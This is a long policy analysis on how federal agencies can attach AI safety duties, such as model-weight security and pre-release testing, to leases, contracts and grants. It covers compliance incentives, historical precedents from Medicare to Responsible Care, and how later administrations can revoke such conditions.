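The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform on the day of the President's order. In early March 2026 it published a draft clause that would extend the Pentagon's approach to civilian purchasing. The clause would require companies selling AI through the GSA's main catalogue to license their systems for any lawful government purpose. It would also bar those systems from refusing to produce answers or analyses because of the supplier's own discretionary policies.

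The same draft protected the government as a customer. Suppliers could not use government data to train models for others and would have to report security incidents. The draft also favoured American AI systems and gave the clause priority over a supplier's ordinary commercial terms.

One objection is that many catalogue sellers are resellers, who would be promising how a model behaves even though they cannot change how a frontier developer trains it. Another is that "lawful" sets a low minimum in areas where Congress has not yet legislated, which was Anthropic's point about surveillance. The ban on refusals is also too broad. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for making a nerve agent, because the answers would be dangerous in anyone's hands, and civilian agencies rarely need them. The GSA could meet that objection by letting suppliers keep safeguards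 against a short list of catastrophic uses and requiring them to disclose any other restrictions before the sale.

The GSA at least published its terms, while the Pentagon negotiated in private. But refusing a standard clause would harm a developer more, because the developer would lose access to many agencies at once.

### When the refused term is a safety duty

Suppose the Pentagon put the example duty into a purchase contract and a developer refused it. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would help the government, since rejecting a contract term is not in itself protected speech. Excluding a developer for refusing the security half of the duty would also fit the supply-chain statutes much better than the Anthropic designation did, because a saboteur could exploit badly protected weights and would be a nefarious actor even on Henderson's reading. Refusing to let evaluators test a model before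 delivery would be a reasonable ground for exclusion too, because the department could not check for hidden functions. If the developer refused to delay a public release, the Pentagon could choose another supplier but should not call the company a supply-chain risk for that reason, since the delay does little to protect the department's own copy.

The same reasoning also works for an administration that wants safeguards removed. Anthropic deliberately built Claude to refuse to help make biological weapons, and under the majority's definition, enforcing that restriction could count as manipulating the product. A later secretary could demand a version without such refusals and exclude any developer that said no. Neither court's reasoning gives special protection to contract terms that make AI safer. An official who welcomes the D.C. Circuit's ruling as support for safety conditions should expect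 others to use it against those conditions.

An agency can limit this danger by stating the price of refusal when it offers the benefit. The terms for a lease or a contract could include a sentence like this one, whose wording is invented:

> An applicant that declines these terms is ineligible for this award. The agency shall not treat the refusal, or anything the applicant says about it, as a ground for any other exclusion.

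The agency could still exclude a developer later if it had separate evidence of a security threat. In that case it should give the company its reasons and time to answer, consider milder measures first, and have someone other than the negotiator assess the risk. The Pentagon took none of these steps before it announced Anthropic's designation. Taking them would have done it little harm, since it said it had other suppliers ready.

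## Estimate who will accept, and compare the record of earlier programmes

Money probably determines whether a developer accepts conditions in most cases, but not all. Anthropic turned down a contract term even though the agreement was worth up to $200 million. An official can use two simple rules to forecast how developers would respond to the two-part duty.

### Two decision rules

A developer that cares only about money accepts a condition when the benefit is worth more than the cost of complying. It obeys a law when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds that cost.

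In an invented example, five developers, A to E, value a federal site with a power supply at $500 million, $200 million, $80 million, $30 million and nothing, respectively. Meeting the security standard and waiting 30 days would cost each of them $60 million. A, B and C accept. D declines because it would lose $30 million, and E declines because it already has all the land and power it wants.

Suppose a law imposes the same duty, with a $100 million penalty and a 70% chance of detection. Breaking it costs $70 million on average, more than complying costs, so all five obey. If the penalty is $1 million, about the most California's law allows for one violation, the average cost of breaking the law falls to $700,000 and none of them obeys. Better detection wouldn't help, because even if every violation were caught, the fine would be much cheaper than complying. With a 70% chance of detection,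 the penalty has to exceed about $86 million before money alone makes any of them obey.

The forecast of three acceptances assumes that developers who sign also comply. Suppose instead that a developer can sign and then cheat, that the government has the same 70% chance of noticing, and that a developer caught cheating loses the whole benefit but faces no other penalty.

| Developer | Value of the benefit | Gain from signing and complying | Average gain from signing and cheating | Most profitable choice |
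|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 million | $440 million | $150 million | Comply |
| B | $200 million | $140 million | $60 million | Comply |
| C | $80 million | $20 million | $24 million | Cheat |
| D | $30 million | –$30 million | $9 million | Cheat |
| E | $0 | –$60 million | $0 | Decline |

Four developers now sign, but only two comply. An official who counted signatures would think the programme had improved. A fairly small penalty would fix this. If a developer caught cheating also had to pay $15 million, C would make only $13.5 million on average by cheating, so it would comply. D would lose money by cheating, so it would decline to sign. Inspecting a developer's security before the benefit begins, as the model clause requires, also removes much of the opportunity to cheat.

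### Why the riskiest developers may decline

Three acceptances out of five could remove most of the risk or rather little of it, depending on how much of it those three developers account for. Suppose A, B and C accept. If E accounts for half of the total risk from stolen or untested models and the other four share the rest equally, A, B and C account for only 37.5%. If A accounts for half instead, they account for 75%.

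There are two good reasons to fear the first case. The example gave every developer the same cost, but a company with poor security has more work to do to reach the standard. If reaching it cost C $100 million instead of $60 million, C would decline. A company that expects its model to do badly in testing also has more to lose by letting evaluators in. Economists call this adverse selection, because the terms drive away the companies that the programme most needs to reach.

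However, the developers that train the most capable models also tend to need the most power and land, so they may value the benefit most. Nobody can say in general which effect is stronger, but there are so few frontier developers that an official can estimate each company's position from its building plans, its power contracts and what is known about its security.

Each developer's decision also depends on what the others do. The 30-day wait harms A less if B is waiting too, so A may be willing to accept it only if B already has. An agency could offer leases in which the wait takes effect only when a stated number of developers have accepted it.

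### What reputation and habit add

A company that publicly refuses a safety condition may worry its customers, insurers and employees, which raises the value of accepting. Breaking a law looks worse still, and a lawsuit from a state attorney general could cost a developer far more in lost business than a $1 million fine. This is one reason to expect some companies to obey laws that the second rule predicts they will break. Many managers also obey the law simply because it is the law. Reputation is a weaker incentive when outsiders can't see what a company does, and hardly anyone outside a developer can judge how well it guards its model weights.

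Habit matters because much of the cost of complying comes upfront. Suppose that $50 million of the $60 million pays for new hardware, access controls and training, and the other $10 million pays to run them. A developer that later gives up its lease has already spent the $50 million, so it will keep the controls if it thinks they prevent more than $10 million in losses. The 30-day wait requires no comparable upfront investment, so a developer that left the programme could drop it at the next release.

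No safety condition on frontier developers has been in force long enough to test these forecasts. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, employers, biology laboratories and chemical plants.

### Medicare and segregated hospitals

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by anyone who received federal money, but hospitals in the South remained largely segregated. WHYY's *Medicare and the desegregation of health care* quotes the lawyer Michael Meltsner as saying that "almost nothing happened" at first. Hospitals didn't yet depend much on federal money, and lawyers lacked the resources to sue them one by one. In the second half of 1965, a federal commission surveyed 39 hospitals in Southern and border states and found that 26 still discriminated.

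Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, was due to start paying hospitals on July 1, 1966. Early that year the Johnson administration decided to withhold this money from each hospital until inspectors had certified that it complied with Title VI. The condition came from a statute, but officials chose to enforce it before paying. *Conditions of Participation* (Sanford, 2023) stresses that they could easily have put the smooth launch of Medicare first.

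*Hospital Title VI Enforcement During the implementation of Medicare* (Smith, 2023) reports that the office in charge had five staff, no travel budget and almost 8,000 facilities to certify. The health secretary told every part of the department to lend the office volunteers and pay their salaries and travel. If too few volunteered, the department would draft staff. Hundreds of people took a short training course and then inspected hospitals, often with help from local activists and Black hospital workers who knew where to look.

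In April, officials estimated that only a quarter of Southern hospitals complied. By July 1, according to Sanford, they put the figure at over 70%, and at more than 90% nationwide. The government had also made its threat credible by preparing to take Medicare patients to federal hospitals if local ones refused to comply. *Imposing Policy on Reluctant Actors* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2020) reports that by November the government had certified more than 7,000 hospitals, while 214 in the South had chosen to stay segregated and forgo federal funding.

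This is the most impressive result of any of these programmes. There was no comparison group, but it is hard to think what else could have changed so many hospitals in three months. Many of the hospitals that refused seem to have complied later. Anderson and colleagues tracked 403 counties in five Deep South states. In 1967, Black mothers in 335 of these counties could reach a certified hospital in their own county or an adjacent one, and by 1969 this had risen to 385 counties.

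Certified hospitals were not always integrated. Some hid their segregation signs under pictures during inspections, or placed patients in beds to make the wards look integrated. One witness told Congress in 1973 that a Mississippi hospital expecting a visit could simply move the beds. Smith describes a New Orleans hospital that admitted every patient who came and gave them all unsegregated rooms, but whose doctors had secretly agreed to send their Black patients elsewhere. Because the government had exempted doctors from the condition, the hospital complied fully on paper while its patients remained white.

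To measure whether certification saved lives, Anderson and colleagues compared deaths among Black infants aged one to eleven months before and after each county gained access to a certified hospital, using other counties to allow for wider trends. This was a sensible group to study because hospitals could by then treat the pneumonia and stomach infections that killed many of these infants. They found no benefit. Deaths in this group fell from 21.8 to 12.8 per 1,000 births between 1965 and 1973, and their estimates suggest that certification caused less than 3% of the fall.

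That conclusion conflicts with a 2006 study by Almond and colleagues, which found that access to certified hospitals sharply reduced Black infant deaths in Mississippi. Anderson and colleagues reply that the earlier study could not separate the effect of certification from simultaneous statewide changes. Their larger sample handles this problem better. But infant deaths are only one measure, and Anderson and colleagues also cite research in the Mississippi Delta that linked access to a certified hospital with 35% fewer pneumonia deaths among older non-white people. The campaign did end open segregation in most hospitals, which was worth doing whatever happened to death rates.

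An AI agency could copy this method by withholding the benefit until an inspector has visited, borrowing staff from other agencies if it has too few, and asking employees what really happens. It should also bind whoever makes the important decisions. In New Orleans that meant the doctors, and in a leased data centre it means the developer, even if a cloud company signed the lease. Security inspectors would have a harder job than the hospital inspectors did, because a badly configured server is harder to recognise than a segregated ward.

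The hospitals' acceptance rate is a poor guide to what AI developers would do. Medicare was about to pay for the care of most older Americans, and no private source could replace that money, whereas a frontier developer can raise billions from investors and build on private land. Each refusal would also matter more in an AI programme. The 214 hospitals that refused were a small share of the total, and the harm they did was mostly local. If one of five frontier developers refused, a fifth of the industry would be outside the programme, and a model stolen from that company could do harm anywhere.

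### Hiring duties for federal contractors

Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, is a closer legal parallel because a President created the duty without a new statute. It prohibited federal contractors from discriminating in employment and required them to take "affirmative action", meaning active steps to give excluded groups a fair chance. A contractor with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 had to write a plan for each workplace that compared the workforce with the qualified people available locally and set goals for closing any gap. The duty covered every company workplace, including those that did no government work.

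Contractors differ from other companies, so simply comparing them would prove little. In *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, Kurtulus (2015) used reports from more than 100,000 large companies between 1973 and 2003 to track how each company's workforce changed when it gained or lost contractor status. Becoming a contractor raised the share of Black women in the workforce by 0.041 percentage points on average and the share of Black men by 0.040. The shares of Native American women and men rose by 0.008 and 0.014 points, while the share of white women fell by 0.122 points. Kurtulus found no clear effect for Hispanic or Asian workers.

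These effects are tiny, but Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, found a much larger one using similar reports for individual workplaces from 1978 to 2004. The Black share of a workplace's employees was flat before the company became a contractor, then rose steadily, by about 0.8 percentage points over five years. The average Black share was about 14%, so the change was noticeable but modest.

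Miller also found that after companies stopped being contractors, the Black share at their workplaces rose by roughly another 0.8 points over the next five years, although the duty no longer applied. Kurtulus also found that the gains lasted for at least two years after a contract ended. Hope of another contract doesn't seem to explain Miller's result, because companies that later won one behaved no differently from those that didn't. Miller's preferred explanation is that the duty made employers invest in better ways of finding and assessing applicants, such as job tests and links with schools, and that they kept using them. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

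If the effect lasts, it also helps explain why the two estimates differ. A comparison of contractors with non-contractors counts many former contractors as non-contractors. If those companies still hire differently because of the order, the comparison understates the order's effect. Miller's argument is convincing, and the larger estimate is probably closer to the truth for that period.

The effect seems to have disappeared later. In *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022) matched contract records to the job histories of workers in 18 states and the District of Columbia. They found no increase in the Black share of employees at firms that came under the order between 2001 and 2014. In an early version, they also compared contractors just above and below the $50,000 threshold to separate the effect of having to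 write a plan from the effect of winning government business. Neither the plans nor government audits made a detectable difference, and they concluded that companies were complying with the rules as written without changing whom they employed.

Weak enforcement is the most likely reason. The Labor Department audited only about 1% of covered workplaces a year. According to Miller, the government had barred just 43 companies from contracts by 2001, out of perhaps 500,000 that had held contracts since 1972. It later reinstated about 60% of them, typically after less than ten months. A company that thought only about money would have ignored the order, but some evidently followed it in the earlier decades, perhaps because they feared lawsuits or bad publicity, or because their managers agreed with the aim. Kurtulus found that progress was fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s, and slowed sharply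 after the Reagan administration cut enforcement.

Miller and Segal (2012), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, studied American police forces and other law enforcement agencies that had to adopt affirmative action after discrimination lawsuits. Black employment rose by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, and the gains had not eroded 15 years after the duty ended. This is more than five times the effect that Miller found among contractors. But the agencies had no choice about the duty, many faced court-ordered hiring quotas, and they may have had more room to improve. This rough comparison suggests that a firm order to a named employer can achieve more than a general duty to make an effort, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from compulsion.

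President Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, in *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (Federal Register, 2025). He let contractors follow the old rules for another 90 days but told the Labor Department to immediately stop holding them responsible for affirmative action. In place of the old condition, contractors and grant recipients must now certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law, and agree that obeying that law is material to the government's decision to pay them. This wording makes it easier to sue them under the False Claims Act.

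The old regulations formally remained in place until October 26, 2026, when the Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) took effect. The Civil Rights Act's general ban on job discrimination and contractors' separate duties towards disabled workers and veterans survived because Congress had written them into law.

For AI, the most useful finding is that a temporary condition can have lasting effects if it makes a company build something worth keeping. Secure hardware and access controls seem at least as likely to last as a better hiring process. The order's poor enforcement would also be easier to avoid, because an agency could inspect every frontier developer annually with a modest staff, while auditing hundreds of thousands of companies every year would be impossible. The agency should check whether an attacker could get at the weights,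 since the order's later record shows that a written plan may achieve little.

A disadvantage of having so few developers is that the effect of a lease condition would be hard to measure. Miller could detect a change of less than one percentage point because the data covered tens of thousands of workplaces. With five developers, no statistical method could separate that effect from everything else that happened that year. Officials would have to rely on direct evidence, such as repeated attempts by hired experts to break in.

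### Laboratories outside the NIH guidelines

In the 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different organisms, and some worried that this might create a dangerous microbe. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines in 1976. The guidelines sort experiments by risk, set the level of containment for each, and require every institution to have a biosafety committee that reviews its experiments. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its NIH funding for this kind of research or be required to seek approval for each project in advance.

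If an institution receives any NIH support for research of this kind, all such research there must follow the guidelines, including privately funded projects. The rule makes sense because a microbe can escape just as easily from a privately funded experiment. It resembles a lease term that covers every model a tenant trains. It also shows that institutions will accept broad terms if they need the benefit enough, since a university that does serious biology can hardly manage without NIH support.

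A company that takes no federal research money can ignore the guidelines unless another law or contract applies them. Many companies follow them anyway, partly to reassure neighbours and investors, and NIH lets them register their committees voluntarily, but they have no grant to lose if they stop complying. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for all such research in the city, whoever paid for it. The city council thus turned a funding condition into direct regulation without having to write the technical rules itself. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan oversight of dangerous biological research that has no federal funding, and to propose legislation wherever they lacked the authority.

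No one seems to have measured the effect of the guidelines as Miller measured the effect of the contractor order. Doing so would be difficult because most of the big university laboratories came under the guidelines at about the same time, and serious accidents are rare. So we shouldn't credit the guidelines alone for the rarity of accidents.

Frontier developers look more like the private laboratories than the universities, because losing a federal grant would hardly affect them. In biology, this gap in coverage was tolerable for a long time because universities did much of the research, but the AI companies that the condition might miss do the most advanced work in their field. For policymakers, Cambridge is the encouraging part of this history, because a tested condition became law there within a year.

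### Responsible Care and other voluntary programmes

The American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, in 1988. Four years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to commit to codes on pollution, plant safety and similar matters. At first no outsider checked whether they followed the codes, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

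Such a programme is an extreme case of the first decision rule. The benefit is mostly reputation, and members can enjoy it without doing much, so joining places almost no real burden on them. The rule predicts that many companies will join but few will change their behaviour.

Testing this requires comparing members with non-members, because the whole industry was getting cleaner. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the two groups in a 2000 article, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, which covered more than 3,000 chemical facilities over about a decade, and found that members improved more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion in 2013, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* Using data on 1,867 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by how toxic it was, by about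 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

A membership badge may therefore make things worse, perhaps because it reduces pressure from regulators and the public. The trade association later responded sensibly to this record by making members hire outside auditors.

The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimating that Responsible Care prevented about three a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two thirds. A plausible explanation is that companies had their own reason to use what they learned from the programme about preventing accidents, because an explosion destroys their equipment and stops production, while toxic air mostly harms people downwind.

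A government programme had equally uncertain results. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. About 1,300 joined, and total releases fell by more than half ahead of schedule. Early researchers attributed part of the fall to the programme, but Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna concluded in 2007 that the participants had mostly continued a decline that began before it.

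The AI accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and its members also share a reputation that one bad accident could ruin. Unlike Responsible Care, it included external auditors from the start, and journalists watch a few famous companies much more closely than anyone watched 1,867 chemical plants. But the companies that signed had often made similar promises before. An official judging whether the accord works should so compare their conduct with what they were already doing and with what developers outside the accord do.

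The two halves of the example duty differ in much the same way as accidents and pollution. A developer has its own commercial reasons to prevent theft, much as a chemical company has to prevent explosions, so even a weak programme might improve security by spreading good methods. But if a developer releases a dangerous model too early, other people suffer most of the harm. This is closer to toxic air pollution, where voluntary membership didn't help, so a developer is unlikely to keep to the 30-day wait unless breaking it carries a heavy penalty.

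## Protect the conditions against the next administration

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which included lease terms on testing and the security of model weights, on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. President Trump revoked it 190 days later, on July 23.

Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, revokes Biden's order in one sentence and gives no reason. The White House's fact sheet on the new order, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, says Biden's order would have burdened data centres on federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements", but does not criticise its terms on weight security or testing. Those terms seem to have disappeared because they were in the same document as others that the new administration disliked.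 A drafter could avoid that by putting safety terms in a separate order, though this might not have saved Biden's, since Trump had revoked his main order on AI safety on his first day in office.

The new order kept the plan to build on federal land and added financial support. It directed the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to make sites available, and the Commerce Department to organise loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements for large projects, such as data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The government now offered developers more, but no longer asked them to protect model weights or let anyone test their models. The closest the order comes to a security term is a remark that leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", which presumably refers to protecting the base.

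The Energy Department chose four sites the next day, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and invited bids for them that autumn. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's guide, *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, the department planned to judge bids on technological readiness, finances and plans for obtaining permits. The firm describes no duty to protect model weights or submit to testing at any of the four sites. The department's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for the Tennessee site, came with a draft lease. Bidders base their prices on such a draft, so an official who wants a safety term should put it there rather than wait for the final negotiations.

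A version of one security condition in Biden's order, that tenants disclose their investors, outlived the order, probably because both administrations wanted it. A summary of the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land*, the request for bids in South Carolina, lists majority American ownership and a review for foreign influence among the requirements. The Department of Energy's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer* (2025) provides for a similar check in Kentucky.

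At least one of these leases was still open to change in the summer of 2026. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) announced that Amentum, an engineering company, would negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre in South Carolina. The choice was not a final award, and any agreement would be subject to safety and security evaluations. Officials could use those evaluations to ask for protection of model weights, though the evaluations were probably intended for the nuclear site. Amentum doesn't train frontier models, so the lease would also have to bind whichever developer rents the computers.

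The Energy Department had not yet invited bids when Trump revoked the Biden order, so none of its tenants had agreed to the order's terms. The revocation would not have released a tenant that had already signed a lease with those terms, because they would bind the tenant until someone with authority over the lease waived or changed them. An administration that wants its conditions to last should therefore sign agreements early in its term.

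An administration can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, and it also covered some model weights. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. A law firm's note from early 2026, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, describes the worldwide licence requirements as "scrapped" but still present in the regulations. Companies could not tell from the regulations alone which requirements the bureau still enforced. The diffusion rule had absorbed a 2023 requirement to get a licence before sending such chips to the foreign offices of companies based in China and certain other countries. After questions from exporters, the bureau had to explain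 that it still enforced that part, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

### How a condition ends

Revocation is the most visible way to end a condition. A President withdraws an order, or an agency repeals a rule, and publishes the decision. A waiver is harder to notice because it excuses a developer from a duty that stays in the text. It needs only the government's agreement, which may be just an email or an official's failure to object to a missing report.

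A new administration can amend a signed agreement to remove the safety duty. The developer has to consent, but few companies would insist on keeping an expensive obligation. A lease can also run out, after which the developer may leave or negotiate new terms. Officials can also leave the clause out of the next contract. They don't have to announce this, so outsiders may not notice for years.

The weight-security terms at the Energy Department's sites ended with a revocation, after which the requests for bids didn't mention them. An agency can make such terms harder to omit by adopting a standard clause that goes into every lease unless the secretary publishes a reason for leaving it out. The next secretary could drop that policy too, but journalists and congressional committees could ask about the decision.

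### Repealing a rule or a statute

A President can revoke an order quickly, but an agency generally has to repeat the slow procedure for making a binding rule in order to repeal one, and courts check its reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

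A standard safety clause for federal leases is less protected, because the exemption that lets an agency adopt it without taking comments also lets an agency repeal it the same way. An administration can also stop enforcing a rule while it works on repealing it, as one did for 21 months with the affirmative action rules for federal contractors.

The Congressional Review Act also puts rules that an agency finishes late in a presidency at risk. It lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majorities if the President signs the resolution. The agency then may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorises it. The next Congress and President could therefore cancel an AI safety rule completed in an administration's last few months, and later administrations could not reissue it on their own.

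A new President who wants to repeal an AI safety law needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. The President will often lack those votes, but can stop enforcing the law without them. In April 2024 Congress prohibited app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business by January 19, 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. On January 20 Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce it, and he kept extending the pause until a sale closed about a year later, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days.

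Courts seldom intervene in such cases. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress can overcome that presumption by giving the agency guidelines it must follow. A statute that requires the Commerce Department to inspect every covered data centre once a year is harder to neglect than one that only permits inspections. A neglected statute still has an advantage over a deleted lease term, because a later President can resume enforcing it without the developer's consent.

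### Adding a duty to a signed agreement

A safety duty in a signed agreement is easy to remove and hard to put back. The government and the developer can delete it if both agree, and ordinarily nobody else has a right to object. Under an old principle of government contracting, officials should not give up a valuable right for nothing, but a slightly higher rent would be enough in return. But an agency that adds a duty without the developer's consent may breach the agreement and owe damages.

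The leading case is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During a banking crisis in the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, they let the buyers count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill towards the capital that banks have to hold. This asset was roughly the amount by which a failing bank's debts exceeded its assets. In 1989 Congress largely ended this treatment. Three of the buyers sued, including two that regulators had seized for lack of capital. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that Congress could change the law, but that the government had broken its contracts, in which it had agreed to bear the cost of such a change.

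The leases in *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000) are closer to a data centre lease. Two oil companies had paid $156 million for leases off the coast of North Carolina. The leases bound them to existing law and to certain kinds of future regulation. A 1990 statute then stopped the Interior Department from approving their exploration plan for at least 13 months. The Court ruled eight to one that the companies had not agreed to this kind of delay and could have their money back, even though they might never have received permission to drill.

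If a lease has no testing term and Congress later imposes the 30-day wait on federal tenants alone, the tenants would cite *Mobil*. A court might find a 30-day delay too short to justify refunding all the rent, but a developer that lost a month's sales of a leading model could still claim a large sum.

Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government usually owes no damages when a public and general law incidentally interferes with one of its contracts. A statute that imposed the duty on every frontier developer would probably qualify, but one aimed at the government's own tenants probably would not. Direct regulation therefore lets a later Congress raise standards without compensating existing leaseholders.

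A drafter can also reserve the power to add duties. The model clause does so for later versions of the security standard, but not for testing. The clause could let the lessor revise the list of risks in Schedule A, though the tenant's lenders would want a limit on the cost of any revisions.

The government is in a much stronger position under some leases. If earlier secretaries kept the right to cancel a lease of military land at any time, a new secretary can make the tenant accept a safety duty or leave.

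### Ending the whole agreement

Purchase contracts nearly always give the government a similar power, called "termination for convenience". An agency can end a contract even if the contractor has done nothing wrong, and it doesn't have to pay the profits the contractor expected from the remaining work. A contractor can challenge the decision, but usually has to prove something close to bad faith.

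An administration that inherits an AI contract without a safety clause can therefore cancel it and sign a new contract that has one, at least until the agency comes to depend on the model.

Grants traditionally offered recipients more security. In 2020 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added a clause that lets an agency end a grant, where the law allows, if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". From January 2025 the Trump administration used the clause to cancel billions of dollars in grants, often giving little explanation in its letters except that priorities had changed. Twenty states, three governors and the District of Columbia sued. Together they held at least 1,180 active grants, worth about $5.4 billion.

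In July 2026 Indira Talwani, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled for the states. Talwani (2026) held in *State of New Jersey v. United States Office of Management and Budget* that the clause does not let an agency cancel a grant over goals or priorities it identified after making the award. Talwani found the states' reading of the clause more natural but the government's possible, so she relied more on the surrounding rules. Those rules require agencies to tell applicants a programme's goals and priorities in advance, which would be pointless if officials could replace them a week after the award. The government's reading would also let an agency describe almost any reason for ending a grant as a new priority, leaving little need for the other grounds for termination. OMB had assured worried commenters in 2020 that agencies could not use the clause to end grants arbitrarily.

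Under the ruling, agencies can still set new priorities for future grants and cancel existing grants for non-compliance, according to *Court Declares Unlawful Federal Grant Terminations* (Hontos, Gillespie and Ashley, 2026). OMB may also change the clause. In May 2026, it and 41 other agencies proposed rewriting the grant rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the proposal would let an agency end an award that no longer advances the agency's priorities or the national interest, and that OMB deliberately copied this idea from termination for convenience.

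Congress has blocked the proposal only until December 11, 2026, through a temporary spending law that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) argues for a permanent ban, because political appointees could otherwise use grants to punish people who disagree with the President. Some agencies are already moving to add parts of the proposal to their own policies, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from an association of biologists.

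The Massachusetts ruling would protect an AI developer's grant better than it would protect a safety condition in that grant. If a developer received federal money for computing power and promised to meet a security standard, a new administration could not cancel the grant merely because its priorities differed, but it could stop checking whether the developer met the standard. If OMB's proposal takes effect, a safety-minded administration could more easily cancel grants that lack safety terms, and one opposed to such terms could more easily cancel grants that have them. Developers would then have less reason to make long-term promises in return for a grant.

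A second ruling, in August 2026, concerned conditions that an administration had added. The health and housing departments had required grant recipients to comply with present and future executive orders as the agency directed, and not to use the money to promote "gender ideology". *Federal Court Vacates HHS and HUD Grant Conditions* (2026), another Wiley alert, reports that a federal court in Rhode Island struck these conditions down for all recipients, including those that had not sued. The departments had offered no real reason beyond the President's orders. They had also ignored that existing recipients had built their programmes around the old terms, and had not considered how hard the new terms would be to understand and follow. The court did not decide whether the departments had authority to impose the conditions, so they can try to impose them again with better reasons.

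An agency that adds the example duty to its standard terms should therefore record its own reasons for each half of the duty and consider how the change would burden the developers it already deals with. The next administration would, in principle, also need reasons to remove the duty, but a removal is much less likely to reach a court because the developers with the clearest right to sue would welcome it.

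### Money instead of reinstatement

A company that wrongly loses a federal contract or grant often cannot get it back. The Tucker Act sends contract claims for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court that can award money but has no general power to issue injunctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026) describes how the Supreme Court applied this to grants in two emergency orders in 2025. In April, the Supreme Court indicated that a challenge to the cancellation of teacher-training grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. In August, Justice Barrett's deciding vote split a dispute over medical research grants, so that an ordinary federal court could rule on the agency's guidance but claims over the cancelled grants had to go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court cannot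 hear a claim while another court is considering one based on substantially the same facts, so a recipient might have to bring the two cases one after the other.

The same routing would probably apply to a developer that lost a leased site. The developer might win damages years later, after a rival had moved in. A developer that expects this will demand more from the government before accepting a costly safety duty. Congress could make federal promises more reliable by giving the Court of Federal Claims power to issue injunctions, or by letting ordinary federal courts reinstate awards.

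### Conditions fixed by statute

Congress can best protect a condition by writing it into the statute that authorises the benefit. If the law on leasing land prohibited any lease for AI training without the two-part duty, a President could not revoke the duty, and a secretary would have no power to sign a lease that omitted it.

Some waivers will be sensible, so Congress should allow them but make them slow and public. It could borrow from the procedure for cutting off federal money under Title VI, the civil rights law that officials enforced against segregated hospitals. An agency that finds discrimination must notify the recipient, seek voluntary compliance and offer a formal hearing. It must then report to committees of Congress and wait 30 days. For a safety waiver, the report and the wait would probably be enough, because they would give Congress time to object before a developer released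 an untested model.

A ban in a spending law is easier to pass, as the freeze on OMB's proposal shows, but Congress usually has to renew it every year.

### Long leases and staged benefits

A lease can remain in force through several presidencies. For the South Carolina site, the National Nuclear Security Administration was willing to negotiate a lease of up to 50 years. McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* that the Idaho leases allow for at least ten years of operation, after up to three and a half years of preparation and construction. A lease can also attach its obligations to the land, so that they bind a company that buys out the tenant or a bank that takes over after a default.

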